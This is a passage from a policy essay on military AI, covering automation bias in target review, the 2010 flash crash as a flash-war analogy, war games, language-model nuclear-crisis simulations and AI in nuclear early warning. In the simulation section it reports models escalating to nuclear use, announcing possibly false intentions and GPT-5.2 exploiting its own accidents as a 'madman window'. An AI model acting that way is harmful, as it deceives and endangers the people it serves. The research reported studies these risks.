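*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports a more recent experiment that is closer to targeting. More than 500 people viewed a rapid series of images and decided whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. They then received a robot's assessment, which was random. When it differed from theirs, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than chance. These participants had at least formed their own judgement first, which a reviewer who starts from the machine's proposal has not done.

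In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew a lot.

None of these experiments tested officers who review targets for a living. Students have less training and nothing at stake, so officers might do better. Officers might also do worse, because they answer to superiors, have quotas to meet and work night shifts while tired. The experiments show that the bias is real and can be large, but they do not measure how many wrong targets an experienced team would approve.

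### Control that survives the hurry

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that a person can have the formal power to decide and still lose control. They extend the idea of meaningful human control, usually discussed in debates about autonomous weapons, to decision-support systems because they think an officer using such a system can lose control in the same way.

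Their argument starts with time pressure. In the Gaza reports, superiors pressed reviewers to keep up with the software, and one officer said his superiors judged his unit by how many targets it produced. Under such pressure, people fall back on quick, intuitive judgements, which tend to stay close to whatever they see first. Reviewers first see a name on a list, and finding reasons not to target that person takes effort.

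Officers also have an incentive to accept the machine's proposals. An officer who wrongly overrides the machine will personally take the blame, but one who accepts a bad proposal can blame the machine. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that such an officer no longer works as a fail-safe, which they consider the most important role in human control. They require that people be able to judge whether the software's assessment of the situation is correct, think about its advice, weigh the likely effects of acting on it, and reject it. They apply the same test to nuclear warning, where time is inherently short.

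They also conclude that an army that knows about a tenth of its targets are wrong accepts the near-certainty of attacking people the law forbids it to attack. If each target has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, a commander who approves ten has a 65 percent chance of approving at least one mistake, and after 44 the chance is 99 percent. But people working without software make mistakes too, so any army that approves enough targets will eventually attack a wrong one. The stronger part of the legal case is that officers reportedly skipped feasible checks. That depends on whether the anonymous officers described the practice accurately, and Israel denies that they did.

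Amoroso and colleagues propose three remedies:

- **Design.** Software should slow people down at the most serious decisions, present its reasons in a form they can follow, and warn them when they seem to be relying on it too much.
- **Responsibility.** Armed forces should specify who answers for what, from the engineers who design a system to the commanders who use it.
- **Training.** Reviewers should learn how the software fails and practise doubting it, as well as learning which buttons to press.

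The second remedy may matter more than it seems. One of the Israeli officers said that he added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. In retrospect, he called it a serious decision. That decision and the choice of Lavender's cut-off score each probably affected more lives than any single 20-second review. Neither looks like the approval of a target, so a rule that applies only to the final approval would not cover them.

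Horowitz and Kahn's results give some support to training, though a short course might move people from distrust to overconfidence. Training also cannot do much for someone who has 20 seconds to check a target, and neither can a readable display if there is no time to read it.

None of the three remedies directly limits how many proposals a reviewer has to handle, although that number creates the time pressure. Armed forces could cap it by having the software stop adding targets to the queue when reviewers fall behind. For autonomous weapons, Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. B. said he spent 20 seconds, four times as long, and thought he added only a stamp of approval.

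### When software gives people more time

Software can also make reviews better. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. In a ten-hour shift, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. If software halved the collection time, the analyst would have more than five hours. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without making judgements worse.

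That conclusion rests mainly on what the software can do, not on counts of wrong targets. The gain also depends on how commanders use the time the software saves. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. The gain there was a smaller staff. If both cells handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller one was responsible for about 100 times as many.

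The software is also not necessarily more accurate than the people it relieves. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather. Newer versions are probably better. But even a program that is worse than an analyst at identifying vehicles may be very good at detecting when two records disagree, because that task depends more on repeated checking than on judgement.

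Central Command has moved in this direction since Minab. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use. The command also uses more public information and has tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

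Such flags could save a lot of time. Suppose 20 teams have to review 1,000 targets in a day, and software flags 50 of them as doubtful. If the teams spend five minutes on each of the other 950, they have about eight hours of team time for each doubtful one, instead of the 29 minutes they would have if they divided their time equally. This is the strongest argument for using software in reviews, because it lets people spend more time on the targets most likely to be mistakes.

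It works only if the dangerous cases are among the 50. A program that compares several military databases will find nothing wrong if they all copied the same outdated entry, so a public map may be more useful than another classified record. Reviewers may also be less careful with the 950 unflagged targets, as the students were when their aid gave no alert. And Maven cannot itself correct the military's authoritative databases, so an analyst who finds a school where the record shows a barracks has to get somebody to change the record. Otherwise, the building could appear on the next list.

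## Do automated opponents escalate? Markets, war games and language models

Even if officers caught every wrong target, two automated forces could still drive each other into a larger fight. Nobody has recorded a flash war of this kind, so the evidence comes from partial analogies: a stock market crash, war games between people, and simulations in which language models play national leaders.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

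The crash began with one large sale. Staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the crash in a report that September. At 2:32 pm on an already turbulent day, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall in prices. It left the sale to a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

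At first, other traders' programs bought many of the contracts. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, describes how high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, traded back and forth. Each trade added to the volume, so the fund's program sold faster even though buyers were disappearing.

The program's rule looks harmless in isolation, because each contract it sold raised its target for the next minute by only 0.09 contracts, too little for its sales to grow on their own. They could grow only if each contract led to more than eleven trades within the minute (1 ÷ 0.09), and only other people's programs could supply the rest. The danger came from the combination of rules, as it does with the response ratios of two armies.

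By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price of the E-mini had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. Orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. Software at the exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. After the pause, the price steadied and rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes. Trading in individual shares was disrupted for longer. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

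CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, objected that the fund's sale was a legitimate hedge and made up less than 9 percent of trading while it lasted. But the fund had set its program to sell at about that rate however thin the market became, so the figure shows only that the program followed its rule. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) analysed trading records from that day and the three before it. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last few contracts at the best price before slower traders could. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls high-frequency programs the primary drivers of the crash, which goes beyond that evidence.

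The crash supports part of the flash-war argument, because separately written programs produced a result within minutes that none of their owners intended. Yet such programs trade with each other every working day and rarely cause a crash on that scale. That record may understate the risk for armies, since traders can adjust their programs after each day's trading, while two armies' programs might first interact during a crisis. The crash also differs from a flash war because it was partly caused by buyers withdrawing, whereas an army that withdraws from an exchange of fire reduces the fighting.

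The recovery depended on conditions that no battlefield has. The exchange handled everybody's orders, so it could apply one rule to all of them. During the five-second pause, no E-mini contract could change hands, but a drone already in the air keeps flying while commanders talk. Unlike commanders after a strike, the exchanges could also undo the worst trades that evening.

Markets also keep a shared record of who traded what, down to the second. Investigators still needed 12 days to publish preliminary findings and nearly five months to publish final ones, according to the dates in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Governments in a flash war would have to choose their next step within minutes or hours, each with only its own records.

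### War games between people

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues built a war game around this question for RAND and reported on it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The scenario, which Wong describes in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), is set in a future Asia where China is the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it. All four have AI and autonomous systems. The players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and they changed the settings to show resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

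The players' use of the settings adds a motive that the flash-war argument usually leaves out. Armies might hand control to software because they can't keep up with the enemy, but they might also do it to make a threat more believable, since a government that can no longer hold back looks less likely to be bluffing. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) points to experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may gain credibility for this reason. A government that does this also loses some of its ability to correct a mistake, and its opponent may not be convinced, because it cannot inspect the software settings.

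RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. It rightly called the study exploratory. One escalation in one game is statistically compatible with a true escalation rate of anywhere from about 3 to 100 percent. In such games, people also decide what the imagined machines do, so the result partly reflects how experts expect automation to behave.

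Researchers have mostly used later games to study other questions. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. They tested how well the vehicles performed in battles between company-sized forces. Each game started after fighting had broken out, so the results could not show whether automation would have caused it.

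CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games played in early 2023 by people with at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers ran the games as a randomised trial, varying what players knew about a rival power's use of AI. This design is much stronger than a single game, but it tests how people react to the idea of an automated rival, and an actual one might behave quite differently.

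In a game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, experts considered how American uncrewed vehicles should behave around Chinese ones. According to Breaking Defense, they concluded that new safety protocols would reduce the risk of escalation driven by algorithms even if China ignored them. The game did not set real algorithms against each other, so their conclusion is informed opinion and not evidence that the risk exists.

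### Language models as national leaders

In simulations with language models, real software at least makes the choices. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, with ten runs for each set-up. According to a Stanford HAI policy brief on the study, all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some runs ended in nuclear use. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and the only one not trained with human feedback, which teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

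Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US-Chinese crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by changes in how the scenario was framed. An exercise that December had the opposite result. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) reports that a human team kept raising the stakes and signalling that it was willing to confront China, while an AI team played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation.

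All of those models are now old. Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players announced an intention, which could be false, and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played 14 sides, including both sides of one game against a copy of itself.

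| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Went as far as threatening a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14, both through a simulated accident |

No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved some kind of concession, even when it was losing. The opponent stepped down after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which ranged from alerts and threats to actual use. This percentage is a little like the response ratio *r*, but it records only the direction of a reply and not its size.

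The accidents are also relevant to flash wars. With a small probability, the game replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was unintended. Such an accident happened in 86 percent of the games. We learn little from the opponent's confusion, because Payne built it into the rules. It is more interesting that some players tried to exploit their own accidents. GPT-5.2 reasoned that its accident had opened "a 'madman' window" in which the other side might believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

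Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It did so for one of the six sides it played without a deadline and for all eight it played with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effects from those of the deadlines.

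A deadline in these games also differs from the time pressure on an officer with 20 seconds to check a target. The rules did not give GPT-5.2 less time to answer on the last turn than on the first, but by then a losing position was about to become final. The result is therefore better evidence about a leader who expects irreversible defeat than about fighting at machine speed.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use in a far larger test. The researchers gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini, 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers. The share that recommended either threatening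 or using them ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they counted. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 16 turns, and each player could use a nuclear weapon on any turn. A player with a 2 percent chance of doing so each turn would use one in about 28 percent of games. The actual figures were 64 to 86 percent, so something else must also have contributed. One possible factor is the presence of an opponent, since Jensen and colleagues asked separate questions and nobody retaliated.

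The goal given to AI players may also affect whether they escalate. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes games in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson, who work at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear use. They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they cannot say which difference from Payne's games was decisive.

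If the goal causes the escalation, the earlier studies partly measured the effect of the researchers' own instructions. That would be reassuring about the models but not about their use in war, because armed forces will also give them goals, including fairly ordinary ones such as "settle this on our terms".

### Can instructions calm a model?

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tried two simple remedies. They lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, or added fewer than 50 words to the model's instructions. They tested each change by rerunning one of Rivera's scenarios ten times with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training that they expected to be hard to restrain. Action scores ranged from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

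| Change | Average escalation score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Instruction to balance goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

These are large effects for so little effort. There were also no nuclear attacks with the instruction to think about de-escalation, but this could be chance. Without the instruction, there were about six across all ten games, and if they came from just two of those games, another ten games would have none about 11 percent of the time. Escalation still grew over the 14 days with the instruction, though the score on the last day was about 6.5 instead of 11.1.

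A lower temperature makes a model's answers more uniform, which helps prevent escalation only if its most likely answer is cautious. In the test by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini gave the most consistent answers in crises and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of cases. A commander can add a sentence about de-escalation to a model's instructions, but can just as easily add one demanding victory, as League and Dawson did in their third game.

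Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment tested one small model in one scenario, which is not enough to support that conclusion, especially as the score did not measure whether the countries achieved any of their goals. The experiment does show that when a study uses a single set of instructions, its results may reflect those instructions as much as the model.

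### Advice to leaders and rules for swarms

These simulations are weak evidence of how a swarm would respond to an attack. Payne's players wrote about 780,000 words, roughly 1,200 per player on each turn, weighing their reputations and guessing at the opponent's character. A swarm's response software typically compares sensor readings with thresholds that engineers and commanders have set. It does not weigh its reputation and cannot choose to surrender. Researchers cannot derive a value of *r* for a ship's guns from GPT-5.2's behaviour before a deadline, and a more peaceful model would not make the guns safer. The results would apply more directly if an army let a language model set the thresholds.

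These findings bear more closely on the advice that leaders receive. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer at the US command in Europe who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. That request resembles the questions in the test by Jensen and colleagues, where the same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, at least one answer recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use and at least one did not. Two officers could therefore ask the same model the same question and bring their general very different advice, each with a fluent explanation. Asking the question five times would show whether the answers varied.

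The models' choices also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 percent when advising the United States. An earlier test by Jensen's group, on foreign policy more broadly, found models most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. Jensen and colleagues caution that some differences may reflect real doctrine, since certain states do threaten early nuclear use. But an analyst who asks a model what North Korea will do next could get an answer that reflects the model's training texts more than the current crisis. If that answer makes an attack look likely, it could push leaders towards striking first.

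A model's bad advice still has to persuade a person to act on it. The experiments on automation bias suggest that it sometimes would, though leaders in a crisis usually have more than a few seconds and advisers who disagree with each other. These simulations did not measure how often experienced leaders would follow a model's recommendation, and Jensen and colleagues list the interaction between people and models as a subject for further work.

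### Running opposing systems against each other

A direct test of the flash-war argument would use the response software itself. Two teams would each write software for a force on one side of a simulated border, following realistic rules of engagement and without seeing the other team's work. A referee would then connect the two programs and start every run with the same small incident, such as a stray drone or a false radar contact. An experiment described in War on the Rocks also gave all its human players the same incident, the shootdown of an American reconnaissance aircraft in a fictional Central Asian dispute, so that the organisers could compare their responses.

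The referee would record the size of each reply, which gives *r* directly, and whether the exchange died out before people could have intervened. Changing one condition at a time, such as flight time, sensor errors or a lost radio link, would show which of them pushes *r* above 1. Some runs should require a person to approve each reply, to test whether automation causes the escalation or people would escalate as well.

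The test would need more runs than human players could ever get through, but software could do it. If 300 runs produced no runaway exchange, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. With 50 border incidents a year, that rate would mean a 39 percent chance of at least one runaway exchange annually. After 3,000 runs without one, the upper limit would be 0.1 percent per incident, or about 5 percent per year.

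Rival governments are unlikely to hand over their real programs, but allies could start by testing theirs together. Kreps suggests feeding identical inputs to several units in joint exercises to find out where their responses differ, and the same exercises could let the allies' programs respond to each other. She also warns that exercises without the stress of a real adversary can make a system look readier than it is. Each team should therefore be free to jam, deceive and provoke the other's software.

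If independently written programs almost always let a small incident die out under those conditions, the flash-war argument would be much weaker. If many pairs of programs escalated from a stray drone to a battle, although both teams had been told to avoid one, governments would have good reason to worry about real forces, even without knowing what the enemy's software would do.

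## Does AI in nuclear warning give leaders more time or less?

A runaway exchange between conventional forces would be most dangerous if one of the governments had nuclear weapons and its warning system then reported incoming missiles. Its leaders would have minutes to decide whether to believe the report. Supporters of AI in nuclear warning expect faster software to give leaders more time to decide, while critics expect it to give them less. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports a warning at a disarmament forum that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis.

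### From a launch to a decision

The American procedure is the best documented. Satellites with infrared sensors detect a missile's hot exhaust within a minute or two of launch. Duty officers judge whether the report is credible and, if they think it is, bring senior commanders and then the president into a conference call. Meanwhile, the missile rises into view of ground-based radars, which detect it by reflected radio waves rather than heat and so provide an independent check. If the president orders a response, launch crews still have to receive the order and carry it out.

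Amoroso and colleagues put the typical time from launch to impact at less than 30 minutes. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under half that time. A 30-minute flight might include two minutes for satellites to detect the launch, five for duty officers to assess it, five for the call and briefing, and five at the end to order and launch a response. That would leave the president 13 minutes to decide. A 12-minute flight would leave none, because the briefing would end as the warheads landed. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide.

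The flight time of incoming missiles limits how long leaders have to decide, but the deadline also depends on which of their own weapons they choose to rely on. Missiles in silos sit at known positions, so an attack could destroy them unless they are launched first. Launching them before the enemy's warheads land is called launch on warning. Missiles on submarines at sea can be launched hours or days later. A government willing to rely on them, and sure that somebody would survive to give the order, could wait to see whether the alarm was true.

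### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence headquarters, and at other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Somebody had fed a training exercise into the computer that handled live warnings. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars, found that none had detected a launch, and dismissed the warning after about six minutes.

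On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in a communications device made command posts display missiles that did not exist. The device normally reported zero missiles, and the fault replaced some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, and NORAD's sensors had detected nothing. Officers worked out within a few minutes that the attack was not real. Engineers took longer to find the chip, and the same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

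The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to judge. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more, because its sensors had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided within minutes to report a false alarm. He doubted that the Americans would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the system. He was not certain he was right, and by his own later account, 23 minutes passed before he knew that nothing had happened.

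In both American incidents, the mistake arose between the sensors and the screens, so officers could find it by checking the sensors. Petrov had no such quick check, because ground radars could not confirm or rule out an attack until any missiles would have come over the horizon.

### More time to think or more to check

Nuclear-armed states have not ruled out using AI to detect launches, spot launch preparations or select a response, according to Amoroso and colleagues. The hope is that software will make fewer mistakes than people and finish sooner. In the example of the 30-minute flight, a program that assessed the satellite data in one minute instead of five would give the president 17 minutes instead of 13.

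*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes two heads of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. One said in 2024 that advanced AI gives "decision advantage". His successor said in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to the command's mission because it helps to interpret vast streams of data. Neither quotation shows whether AI helps to judge a missile warning. Kimball worries that speed could weaken oversight of both nuclear decisions and the plans behind them.

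Amoroso and colleagues doubt that leaders would get the extra minutes. A program's accuracy in tests is an average, so nobody can use it to determine whether a particular alarm is one of the program's rare mistakes. Machine-learning systems also make errors that a person looking at the same image would easily avoid, as researchers have shown by feeding them specially altered inputs. And because the software is opaque, an adviser may need longer to find out why it reported an attack than the software took to report it. One mistake could lead to nuclear war, so people have to check every alarm, and checking may take as long as the time gained or longer. In the example, a check longer than four minutes would leave the president with less time than before.

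This argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and the part about opacity is weaker than it looks. The officers in 1979 and 1980 could compare the faulty equipment's output with another source, so they did not have to understand how the equipment worked. If a radar can confirm or refute the alarm, nobody has to work out why the software raised it, and the check can run while aides brief the president. Opacity causes the most delay when there is no independent source to consult, as in Petrov's case.

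Faster software cannot make radar detect a missile sooner, because the missile must first climb into the radar's view. Suppose that happens ten minutes after launch. If the president's briefing ends at 12 minutes, the president already has the radar result. If faster software lets the briefing end at eight minutes, the president gains four minutes to think, but for the first two has only the satellite report and could order a launch on that weaker evidence.

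Software that detects preparations for an attack could give leaders far more time. If it detected crews fuelling missiles, or unusual numbers of submarines leaving port, leaders might have hours or days, which they could use to telephone the other government. But exercises and precautions can look much like these preparations, so this kind of warning would probably produce many more false alarms, and a leader who believed one might decide to strike first.

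A false alarm could also raise the legal question of whether an honest mistake can justify a counterattack. Lawyers call it putative self-defence when a state hits back because it sincerely but wrongly believes it is under attack. Amoroso and colleagues note that the legal debate has mainly concerned cyberattacks. They find the question more troubling for AI in nuclear warning, and they treat the time spent on checks as a legal requirement as well as an ethical one.

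### How far to believe an alarm

Even a very good warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the system detects it, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack is one in a million each day, that the system detects 99 percent of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Over a million days, there would be about one attack and 100 false alarms, so an alarm would have only about a 1 percent chance of being real. Even if engineers cut false alarms by 90 percent, about ten out of 11 alarms would still be false.

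| Situation | Chance of attack that day | Chance of false alarm that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Calm, with a system ten times better | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| Crisis, with ten times as many false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

In a crisis, leaders may reasonably put the chance of an attack that day at one in a thousand. An alarm from the original system is then about 91 percent likely to be real, even though its sensors are no better than before. The political situation affects this probability far more than the tenfold improvement in the technology did.

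This reasoning is sound only if the chance of attack really is one in a thousand. Suppose the crisis began when a sensor error led two drone swarms to exchange fire over a border, and neither government wanted a fight. Each government sees the other's drones attacking and raises its estimate of the chance of a missile attack. If the enemy has no more intention of launching missiles than it had the week before, the chance of attack is still one in a million. Leaders who receive an alarm will then believe it is 91 percent likely to be real, when it is still about 99 percent likely to be false.

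A crisis may also make false alarms more common, because armies jam sensors, fire conventional missiles and use their equipment heavily. The last row of the table shows how much this could matter. Leaders would have no quick way to discover that their system had become less reliable than the one false alarm in 10,000 days stated in its manual.

The probability of a real attack also depends on what the alarm shows, and Petrov's point about the five missiles fits the same formula. Suppose only one real attack in 100 would appear as a handful of missiles, but half of all false alarms would. Seeing a handful then divides the odds of a real attack by 50, which lowers the probability in the crisis example from 91 percent to about 17 percent. Software could apply the same rule, but only if somebody had thought of it before the alarm.

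### Two sensors and one mistake

Adding a second sensor can help more than improving the first. If satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and their errors are independent, both will give one on the same day about once in 100 million days. An alarm from both is then 99 percent likely to be real, even in calm times.

The benefit of a second sensor shrinks quickly if some false alarms have a common cause. If one in 100 of each sensor's false alarms comes from a fault that misleads both, an alarm from both is only about 49 percent likely to be real in calm times. If one in ten does, the likelihood falls to 9 percent, about the same as for an alarm from a single sensor that gives a tenth as many false alarms.

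AI could introduce this kind of correlated error. A program that merges satellite and radar data into one picture might be more accurate on average than officers who study each separately, but a fault in the program could look like agreement between the sensors. Similarly, in 1979 several command posts showed the same false attack because they received it from the same computer. Officers could still check the sensors themselves, but this would be harder if related software, trained on the same simulated attacks, also interpreted the raw data from each one. Simulated data are hard to avoid because there are too few real nuclear attacks to train on.

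A direct link from warning to launch would turn every uncaught false alarm into a war. If one such alarm occurred every 10,000 days on average, the chance of an accidental launch would be 3.6 percent a year and about 31 percent over ten years. No government is known to have built such a link. The Soviet Union came close with Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership, but officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, argued that it gave leaders more time, because they could wait out a doubtful alarm knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. This is a serious argument for some automation, but it depends on the system not passing on launch orders when there has been no attack.

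Partial links between warning and response are more plausible than full ones. An alarm might automatically send bombers into the air or mobile missiles out of their garrisons. The other side's software could classify this as preparation for an attack, and its leaders would raise their own estimate of the risk before anyone knew the alarm was false. In 2024, the head of Strategic Command saw potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Closer integration might help commanders see what is going on, but it would also let errors in conventional targeting affect nuclear decisions more directly.

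Conventional attacks can raise leaders' estimate of how likely a nuclear attack is and also remove a means of checking an alarm. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar near Armavir, and in June 2025 they destroyed Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such attacks need not lead to nuclear war. But Russia knew who was attacking, and Ukraine had no nuclear missiles that a damaged radar might fail to detect. In a war between two nuclear-armed states, a swarm that disabled a radar would leave leaders dependent on their satellites for warning just as they became more inclined to believe an alarm.

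### What governments have promised

Most official commitments deal with the decision to launch. The United States, Britain and France went furthest in 2022, when they pledged to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. "Informing" appears to cover warning and advice. But the pledge does not define involvement. An officer who looked at the software's conclusion for only 20 seconds, as some reviewers of targets in Gaza reportedly did, would arguably be involved.

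In a narrower agreement on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was valuable because China had not joined the three Western powers' pledge, but the agreement does not cover the steps before the decision or provide a way to verify compliance.

American law also leaves room for AI in warning. Section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, U.S. Congress' *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, makes it national policy that AI should not compromise either the validation of messages from command authorities or the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The same section describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of early-warning networks. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons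 in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning while keeping human judgement over the use of weapons. Encode also writes that the law "ensures" this, which is too strong for a statement of policy that sets no procedure for testing or approving warning software.

The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution proposed by Mexico. It demands human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice and rule out systems that initiate decisions on nuclear use autonomously. The risks it lists include automation bias and "shortened action and response windows". The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December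 2025 by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions, but its resolutions do not bind states on such matters.

Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists six of the nine nuclear-armed states as having voted against the nuclear resolution in committee: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Britain and France opposed it even though it takes note of their own pledge. They may have disliked its application to whole communications systems, or its wording on the total elimination of nuclear weapons. The American delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards centralised global control of the technology. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the American vote on the nuclear resolution as consistent with that view.

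Diplomats tried again in spring 2026, at the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The conference decides by consensus, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all belong to the treaty, so an agreed text would have had their support. The draft of 13 May mentioned the risks of AI in connection with nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. A later version called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control". *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) found that the draft of 21 May had replaced that call with a general reference to discussing the risks and benefits of new technologies.

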